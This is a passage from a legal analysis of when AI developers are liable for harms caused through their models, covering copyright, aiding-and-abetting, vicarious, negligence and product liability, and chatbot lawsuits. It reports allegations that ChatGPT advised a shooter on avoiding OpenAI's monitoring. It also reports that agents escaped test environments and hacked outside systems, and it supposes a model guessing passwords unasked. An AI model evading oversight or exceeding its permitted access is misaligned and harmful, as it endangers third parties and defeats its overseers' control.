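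Lee wrote that merely giving employees access to servers and internet accounts would not be enough under *Cox*. But the film companies also alleged that Meta wrote the algorithm and set up private cloud servers for the downloads, and she called these "tools tailored to infringe". This stretches the term, because a cloud server has many lawful uses and an algorithm can download lawful files too. Her conclusion makes more sense as a finding of inducement, which is how she ultimately classified it. A company that sets up a system for copying films and has its staff run it has plainly encouraged them to copy.

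Lee added in a footnote that she did not need to decide whether the film companies had also alleged material contribution. Two months later, Stein ruled that material contribution is not a basis for liability, though Lee's footnote could suggest that it still might be.

Lee and Tigar also reached different results on vicarious liability. Tigar dismissed that claim against NVIDIA, with permission to amend, because the authors had not shown that NVIDIA could stop customers from using pirated books or that access to The Pile attracted customers. Lee allowed the claim against Meta because an employer can control its staff and the film companies had explained in detail why their films would improve Meta's models and thereby attract users. The two decisions are compatible, but Lee's reasoning on financial benefit could apply to almost any developer that trains on valuable works without permission.

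The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic concerns more than 20,000 songs and alleges that the company obtained lyrics from pirate libraries. After *Cox*, the publishers moved their contributory claim from Anthropic to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a co-founder, Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests they did this to focus on what the two men intended.

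Amodei's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, arguing that the allegations amounted only to contributory infringement. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) notes that he did not ask the judge to dismiss the contributory claim. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported in November that a judge had dismissed claims against him and the company but allowed the publishers to amend them. The contributory claim probably survived, since nobody had challenged it.

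The contributory claims in the Meta case and the second Anthropic case are about how people at each company obtained training data, and do not depend on what the finished model can do. E-mails and testimony can reveal executives' purpose in approving a download, even if nobody had a particular purpose for each ability the model later acquired.

### What if a company ignores specific complaints?

Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California ruled in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*. The case is not about AI, but the ruling could matter to any company that hosts a model. A photographer had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleged that it did nothing. The judge let the secondary liability claims proceed, distinguishing *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about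 specific works. Frankfurt Kurnit read the ruling as establishing, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement.

That is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. Cox had also received specific notices about particular accounts, and Thomas mentioned the warnings Cox sent only to show that it had not induced infringement. Ignoring a notice does not encourage anyone to infringe or deprive a service of its lawful uses. Wilful blindness counts only as knowledge, which is not enough for liability.

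A better defence of *Grecco* is that Twitter stored and displayed the pictures itself, while Cox only carried its customers' traffic. If a company leaves files up on its own servers after a hundred complaints, a jury might infer that it wants them there. Thomas's rule leaves little room for that inference, and a footnote in one trial judge's ruling is a weak basis for an exception.

If other courts follow *Grecco*, an AI company that ignores reports of copying will be in a worse position than one that makes even a modest effort to act on them. MiniMax, for example, received a letter documenting specific infringements and kept offering its service. The company in the running example is closer to Cox, because it added a filter after the researchers reported their finding. Their report was also less specific than a notice about a copied picture, because they had found that the model could write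 attacks but had not identified an attack in progress or an account to close.

### Would the same reasoning apply to a break-in?

Except in *Grecco*, the claims that judges have allowed since *Cox* depended on something the company had made or published besides the model, such as NVIDIA's scripts, MiniMax's advertisements or Meta's download system. The claims that plaintiffs abandoned were mostly about the model's general ability to reproduce protected works. The payroll firm in the running example would have the same difficulty. It would have a better case if the AI company had included a ready-made workflow for attacking networks in its coding product, since a judge could consider the workflow separately, as Tigar did with the scripts.

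Copying is also easier to connect to a developer than a break-in is. A studio can compare a generated picture with its own character, and training records may show that the developer copied films featuring that character. Training records would be much less useful to the payroll firm, because a model's ability to carry out attacks does not come from particular documents.

The copyright plaintiffs also had less to lose by giving up their secondary claims. The Times can still argue that OpenAI itself infringed by copying articles to train its models, and the studios allege that Midjourney directly infringes when it produces their characters. Neither claim requires proof of intent. The payroll firm has no similar claim, because training the model did not harm the firm.

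## Can aiding-and-abetting or vicarious liability reach what these tests miss?

A provider can be liable for aiding and abetting if it knows that a particular user plans a particular wrong and helps anyway, whatever it designed its product to do. The rule is much less useful against a provider that knows only that some of its many users will cause harm. Vicarious liability requires no knowledge or intent, but in copyright law it depends on a direct financial benefit from the infringement, which a flat subscription fee probably doesn't provide. For most other wrongs, it mainly covers employers.

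### What counts as knowing assistance?

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, gives the usual civil rule in section 876(b). A person is liable for another's wrongful conduct if they know it is wrongful and give substantial assistance or encouragement. A locksmith who knowingly opens a door for a burglar is therefore liable, even though nearly all the locksmith's work is lawful.

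The leading example is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, who burgled houses at night, and she kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods. During one burglary, Welch killed the homeowner, Michael Halberstam. A federal appeals court in Washington held Hamilton liable for the death, although she had not wanted it or known about that burglary. She knew she was helping with some kind of continuing crime, and violence was a foreseeable result.

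Hamilton was held liable for far more than she intended. If courts applied *Halberstam* broadly to technology companies, a company that knew some of its customers were criminals might be liable for any harm they caused. The Supreme Court has since made such liability very difficult to establish.

### Social media and the Istanbul attack

In 2016 Congress let victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". It named *Halberstam* as the framework for these claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains.

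A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit members and raise money, that their algorithms recommended ISIS posts to users, and that they removed too few of those posts. According to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the claims proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

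Justice Thomas held that an aider must consciously take part in the wrong and try to help it succeed. Failing to act is usually not enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) notes that he considered knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The family had weak evidence of both. The companies' algorithms handled ISIS's posts like anyone else's, and nothing closely connected the platforms to the nightclub attack.

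In *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reads the case as holding that general knowledge about a service open to everyone is not enough for aiding-and-abetting liability. The committee also thinks the reasoning could apply to other statutes that mention aiding and abetting without defining it.

Thomas allowed that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous. He cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had kept sending a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Morphine has lawful uses, but the quantities made the doctor's unlawful purpose obvious.

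### Guns that reached Mexican cartels

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and one distributor, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* recounts. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gunmakers, but Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) describes an exception for a company that knowingly violated certain laws. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the defendants had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

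In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers were making illegal sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale the manufacturers had helped with. It instead accused the whole industry of helping an unknown number of dealers, and a claim that broad requires "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

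Mexico also complained that the companies made guns with Spanish names or decorations from Mexican history, which cartel members liked. Kagan answered that such guns might equally appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. The guns' lawful appeal made it harder to infer that the companies wanted to help traffickers, whereas under a substantial-use test it would have been an automatic defence.

### When does knowing a result amount to intending it?

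Aiding and abetting can be broader than inducement, as Justice Sotomayor explained in *Cox*, even though *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* both require intent. A court can infer intent if the helper was substantially certain that a specific wrong would follow, even if he never advertised or encouraged it. Her example is someone who hands a gun to a person he knows will shoot somebody.

She still thought Cox should win. Supplying an internet connection is not suspicious in itself, and Cox knew only which connection someone had used to infringe. In her example, after three notices about a family home, Cox might be substantially certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers, and in her U.S.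 Supreme Court concurrence she compared those providers to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson*. She concluded that Cox had been at most indifferent to infringement.

The emphasis on the infringer's identity is a little odd. If a man left a loaded gun with a family, certain that one of them would shoot someone with it, hardly anyone would excuse him for not knowing which one. Sotomayor's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that a household needs its internet connection for other things, so continuing to supply it does not suggest a wish to help the infringer.

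The *Cox* majority refused to recognise aiding and abetting as a separate ground of copyright liability, but that does not stop courts from using the Restatement rule for other wrongs. The payroll firm in the running example would probably rely on state common law, because the Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that Congress ordinarily says so when it wants a federal statute to create secondary liability. California courts, for example, generally require the helper to have actual knowledge of the specific wrong.

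### What can an AI company know about its users?

A company that hosts its model can flag worrying conversations for its staff to read, so it may learn who is planning an attack and against whom. A gunmaker or internet provider usually cannot learn this.

| What the company knows | Closest comparison | Could aiding and abetting apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Some users will misuse the model | The gunmakers in *Smith & Wesson* | Probably not, without pervasive and culpable help |
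| Someone misused an account, but not who or whether they will do it again | Cox after a copyright notice | Probably not |
| A particular user is planning a specific attack, and the company lets the model help | Sotomayor's gun example | Yes, if the help is substantial |
| Nothing, because the user runs downloaded weights | A gunmaker whose guns pass through distributors | Almost certainly not |

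The company in the original running example belongs in the first row because it knew from the researchers that an attack was possible but did not know what this subscriber was planning.

Suppose instead that the company's staff had read the subscriber's conversations, realised that he was about to break into the payroll system, and left his account open. The next day the model wrote the attack. The firm would have a good claim against the company, even though the company advertised the model only for chat and coding. *Cox* would protect the company from a copyright claim on similar facts.

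But conversations are often ambiguous. The subscriber might say that the firm hired him to test its security, and he might be telling the truth. People also ask chatbots for help with crime novels. A stored conversation that nobody has read gives the company's employees no knowledge, and an automatic flag may show only that the text contained certain words. Because the law requires near-certainty, it will exclude many cases that would have worried a careful reviewer.

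A developer that releases open weights normally sees none of these conversations. It could be liable if it gave the weights directly to someone it knew was planning an attack, but releasing them for public download is closer to the gunmakers' sales. A company that hosts a model could also reduce its exposure by keeping no logs. Wilful blindness might cover a company that stopped looking because it strongly suspected a particular user, but protecting users' privacy would be a plausible reason not to keep records.

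### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The most important test case for knowing assistance by a chatbot provider arose from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 before killing herself. She had discussed violence with OpenAI's ChatGPT for more than a year.

The law firm Edelson (2026) filed the first seven suits in a California federal court on 29 April, on behalf of victims' families. The families accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of aiding and abetting, negligence and other wrongs. According to the complaints, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. A specialist team concluded that she was a credible threat and urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders closed the account without telling them, and she then opened another.

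OpenAI disputes what its staff knew, saying reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Further suits in September alleged that public relations executives had overruled the safety team, and OpenAI denies their claims, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Altman has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police.

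That failure is central to the lawsuits, but it is a weak basis for an aiding-and-abetting claim because, under *Taamneh*, an omission rarely counts as assistance. The failure matters more to the negligence claims, where OpenAI argues that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

The stronger basis for aiding and abetting is what ChatGPT told the shooter. An amended complaint filed on 8 December quotes her conversations with it. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports allegations that the chatbot gave her advice about firearms and about avoiding OpenAI's monitoring. Answers written for one person's plan help more directly than an algorithm that recommends everybody's posts. OpenAI could still reply that the same model answers every customer, so she did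 not receive the kind of special treatment that mattered in *Taamneh*.

Timing is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI's reviewers learned about her from her first account, but some of the most serious help allegedly came through the second. The plaintiffs will have to show that someone at the company knew about her plan while the model was helping with it. They allege that she told ChatGPT about the earlier ban. If she had told a human employee, a court would often treat the company as knowing it too. The law is much less settled on whether a company knows what a customer tells its software. Extending the employee rule to software would mean treating a company that hosts a model as knowing the contents of every conversation on its servers, and a court that wants evidence of a guilty mind is unlikely to do that.

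OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures are good evidence that the company did not want to help her, but weaker evidence that it did not help, because one useful answer can matter more than many refusals.

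No judge has yet decided whether the plaintiffs have a valid aiding-and-abetting claim. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. If it succeeds, Canadian courts may decide them without relying on *Taamneh*. OpenAI also asked the judge, Jacqueline Corley, to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. A less redacted version of that request became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). So far Corley has ruled on secrecy. On 3 December she refused to keep the quoted conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions.

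### Other lawsuits and a criminal investigation

By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers and others, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Most of the other suits described here are at an early stage, and several allege negligence or a defective product rather than knowing assistance.

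Several suits concern the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. A survivor has also sued, as Sutton (2026) reported in August in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of these cases, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases if no employee had reviewed the gunman's account. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow opposes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

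Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges. He then sued the company on 1 June 2026 and in September asked for an order restricting its development work, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). His complaint is civil, brought under consumer-protection and common law. Also in September, he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported. This may mean he doubts that existing criminal law is enough.

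The clearest allegations of knowledge come from a stalking case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in April 2026. Edelson's *Artificial Intelligence* says OpenAI's systems flagged a user over mass-casualty weapons and closed his account, but a human reviewer restored it. His former girlfriend later sent OpenAI a report naming him as her abuser. If she is right, the company knew who the user was, knew whom he was harassing, and kept serving him. Yet Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, but not aiding and abetting. One likely reason is that negligence doesn't require her to prove anyone at OpenAI meant to help him.

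The estate of a man who killed his mother and himself has also sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let that suit continue alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. The ruling addressed whether the two cases overlapped too much, not whether OpenAI is liable for the killing. Google faces a similar suit, filed in March, over a man whose conversations with its Gemini chatbot allegedly led him to attempt an attack near Miami's airport before his suicide.

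### Vicarious liability without intent

Vicarious liability in copyright law does not require proof of what a company knew. It requires only that the company controlled the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. The theory is that someone who can stop the wrong should not profit by ignoring it. In the standard example, *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a chain of department stores let another company run its record counters and took a percentage of their sales. The chain was liable for the pirated records sold there, although it had not known about them.

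Vicarious liability could cover an ability that a developer never intended or even discovered. If an AI model reproduced a song for a paying user, the copyright owner would not have to prove that the developer had expected it to.

A company that hosts its model would often meet the control requirement, since it has much more control over what its users do than Cox had. A developer that releases open weights loses nearly all of that control once someone downloads them. Its licence may forbid infringement, but the right to sue people who break the licence gives it little ability to supervise them.

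The profit requirement defeated the claim against Cox in the Fourth Circuit, because subscribers owed the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

### Would subscription revenue count?

A flat subscription to an AI service looks much like Cox's monthly fee, but AI companies also charge in other ways.

| How the company charges | Does it profit directly from misuse? |
|---|---|
| Flat monthly fee | Probably not, unless the chance to misuse the model attracts customers |
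| A fee for each request | Arguably, because each unlawful request earns money |
| An extra fee for access with fewer filters | Probably, if customers pay it in order to infringe |
| Nothing, for downloadable weights | Probably not from the download itself |

The exception in the first row could be important. In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), a writer sued AOL because copies of his stories were on its servers. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, considered whether the copies had drawn customers to AOL and found no adequate evidence that they had. A film studio might do better against an image generator, because some people may well subscribe to make pictures of famous characters. Judge Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA partly for lack of evidence of such a draw.

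Charging by the request would make the connection more direct, though the sums could be tiny. In the earlier example of a billion requests at one cent each, the 1,000 that led to break-ins would earn the company $10. A court following the copyright rule might not require a large profit, but it would be strange if liability for millions of dollars in damage depended on whether the company charged by the month or by the request.

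### Can the rule apply to a break-in?

The payroll firm probably could not use the copyright version of vicarious liability. For most other wrongs, vicarious liability mainly applies to employers, who can be liable for what employees do in the course of their work even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. The subscriber was a customer who did not work for the company, so this rule would not make the company responsible for his break-in.

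The rule is more promising in the invoice case, where nobody asked the model to break in. A court could treat the model like an employee, as Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests, and the company's lack of intent would no longer matter. The court would then have to decide whose employee it was. The customer chose the task, as a business does when it hires a temporary clerk from an agency. In those cases, courts usually look at who controlled the details of the work. Here the customer had no control over how the model did the task, but the company could have trained it not to guess passwords. That makes the company the more likely employer if it hosts the model. If the customer had downloaded the weights and connected the model to its own systems, much of that control would have passed to the customer.

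## Do negligence and product liability avoid the question of purpose?

Negligence and product liability largely avoid the question, because the developer's aims matter much less than whether it could foresee the harm and what it could reasonably have done about it. A model's lawful uses still help the developer's case, but a court weighs them against the harm instead of treating them as a complete defence. Victims face other difficulties, especially in holding a developer responsible to strangers for a user's crime. No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

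### Nobody makes a car to crash it

American courts had a similar dispute about cars in the 1960s. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee them. Two years later, another appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors*. A head-on crash had driven a Corvair's steering mechanism into the driver's head. The court held that crashes are a foreseeable result of ordinary driving, so GM had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. *Larsen*'s approach prevailed, and the Chicago court abandoned *Evans* in 1977.

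By the same reasoning, the payroll firm in the running example could concede that the AI company never intended its model to attack computers and sue it for negligence instead.

### What the victim has to prove

| Element of negligence | What it means | The payroll firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The law required the company to take care to protect people like the victim | Uncertain, because the firm was not a customer |
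| Breach | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | Depends on which precautions it left out |
| Factual cause | Proper care would probably have prevented the harm | The firm must show that a better safeguard would have stopped this subscriber |
| Proximate cause | The harm is of the kind that made the conduct careless | Fairly strong, because break-ins are what the filter was for |
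| Damage | The victim suffered a loss that the law compensates | Difficult, because the loss is financial |

Product liability focuses on the product instead of the maker's conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Because this test depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, it is close to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict liability.

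Not every state uses this test. Florida's highest court rejected it in 2015 and kept the older consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets a victim use the consumer-expectations test in suitable cases. Alternatively, the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second option could help someone suing an AI company, because the company has most of the evidence.

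### How much care is enough?

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

Suppose the company's model contributes to 100 break-ins a year even with its filter on, and the average break-in costs victims $200,000. The company could add four more precautions, one after another. The costs below include the value of the lawful requests that each precaution would block.

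| Further precaution | Break-ins prevented | Harm avoided | Cost | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger filter | 40 | $8 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Identity checks for security work | 20 | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Refusing all help with software flaws | 30 | $6 million | $40 million | No |
| Withdrawing the model | 10 | $2 million | About $1 billion | No |

This calculation does not include the company's purpose. Losing lawful uses counts as a cost, which excuses the company from withdrawing the model but not from improving its filter. If the average break-in cost more than about $1.3 million, the company would have to refuse all help with software flaws.

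Factual cause can still defeat the claim. The stronger filter is worth having, but it would stop only 40 of the 100 break-ins, so on these figures alone it probably would not have stopped this one. The firm would need evidence about the particular attack. If the company kept the subscriber's conversations, an expert could run the same requests through a stronger filter to see whether it blocks them. That is a better test than most product cases allow, because an accident such as a car crash cannot be repeated under the same conditions.

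These figures are invented, and a jury would have to rely on rough estimates from rival experts. Breyer's doubts about judges redesigning products therefore also apply here, though courts have made such comparisons for cars and machinery for decades.

### *Garcia* and the question of what counts as a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

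On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service and that product liability covers only products. Conway noted that courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, so she treated the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the decision to give characters human mannerisms. She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

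Conway's ruling on Google came closer to treating a model itself as a product. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, then helped integrate it into the app. Conway held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as the maker of a component part. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the developer, partly because Google had tailored its cloud services to the developer's needs.

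Under the rule Conway applied, a component's maker is liable only if the component is itself defective or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it. A company that merely sells access to a sound model would therefore have a good defence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the component ruling more broadly than that rule supports. He takes it to suggest that anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products could be strictly liable for the harm those products do, which he thinks would push developers to stop letting others build on their models.

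Goldman's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the line between an app's design and its expression is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. A chatbot's tendency to encourage a suicidal user is harder to separate from its words than its age checks are. Even so, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirming that courts now look at how software functions and how its maker designed it.

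No appeals court reviewed the decision. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and it does not bind other courts.

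### *Raine* and the California cases

Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they bring claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

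The family also has a simple argument that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI can hardly argue that blocking was impossible. It could still argue that cutting off a distressed teenager might do more harm than continuing to talk to him, a risk that doesn't arise when it blocks a request for copyrighted material.

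OpenAI blamed the death on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). This defense brings purpose back into the case, but only the claim that the use was unforeseeable helps OpenAI much, because since *Larsen* a maker has had to design for unintended uses it could foresee. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so it had evidently considered that possibility.

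*Raine* has not reached trial. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, over the Raines' opposition, and put them on hold (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

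Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta had recently settled. The most comparable jury verdicts also concern social media. In March, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts suggest that juries will blame software design for psychological harm, but the people harmed were the platforms' own young users, not victims of a user's crime.

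### Can a harm be foreseeable if the ability was not?

A defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child playing with the lamps could foreseeably get burned, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

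A year later, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover caused a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted. The court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although both burn people. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and they show how much the outcome depends on how a judge describes the harm.

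The running example is closer to *Hughes*, because a break-in is an obvious way to misuse a strong coding model and only the details of the attack were unpredictable.

Published safety tests make it hard for developers to claim they didn't know a model could have harmful capabilities. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that OpenAI's safety team found early versions of GPT-4 would readily answer questions about laundering money undetected or killing as many people as possible with one dollar. Henderson and his coauthors also warn that harmful output can arise even if no single text in the training data is problematic. For example, a model that helps design cancer drugs might also describe a new neurotoxin. Anyone training a general-purpose model since then has had public notice that useful skills can have harmful uses.

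In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. Under that standard, a developer that ran no tests of its own could still be liable for a danger that a competent expert would have looked for.

Foreseeability alone will not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because all of them can now foresee that some people will misuse their models. Most cases will depend on what the developer did about that risk.

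The Third Restatement judges a design by the risks that were foreseeable when the maker sold or distributed the product. For open weights, that is the date of release, although a maker that learns of a danger later may have a duty to warn. But the company supplies a hosted model again with every request, so the payroll firm could argue that the company had to meet the standard of care on the day of the break-in, when it already knew about the researchers' finding.

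### Does the subscriber's crime let the company off?

Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a break in the chain of causation. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, alleging that they could have used additives to make their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court ruled for the makers, reasoning that the bombing was not foreseeable enough and that the bombers had altered the fertiliser by mixing it with other ingredients.

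Under an exception in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability on the ground that the stranger turned out to be a thief.

The payroll firm would argue that this exception covers its case. Attacks on computer networks are far more common than fertiliser bombs, and the company built its filter to stop them. The company's model also supplied a working attack instead of a raw ingredient. The company would reply that the subscriber deliberately defeated its precautions. That is a good argument if further precautions would have been too expensive, but in that case the company was not careless to begin with.

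In the Florida State University case, OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360. Not knowing the gunman's plans is a good defense against a failure-to-warn claim, but a weaker one against a claim that the model should have refused certain requests from all users.

When a model acts without instructions, as in the invoice case, there is no criminal to blame. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. It also describes agents that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The groups seek court orders under California's unfair-competition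 law, so their case may not settle what a negligence victim could recover. But these widely reported incidents make it much harder for a developer to call the next one unforeseeable.

### What would a safer design look like?

A victim usually cannot win under the Third Restatement by proving only that a model is dangerous. The victim must also identify a practical alternative, and not selling the model rarely qualifies, because courts are reluctant to condemn a whole category of product.

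For a hosted model, the alternative design could be a stronger filter, identity checks or closer monitoring of accounts, without any change to the weights. A competitor's safeguards or the company's own later versions may show what was practical. Under federal evidence rules, a victim generally cannot use improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. The filter in the running example came before the break-in, so this rule would not exclude it.

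Proving that the model itself should have been different is much harder, because attack skills are so difficult to separate from coding ability.

### Strangers and financial losses

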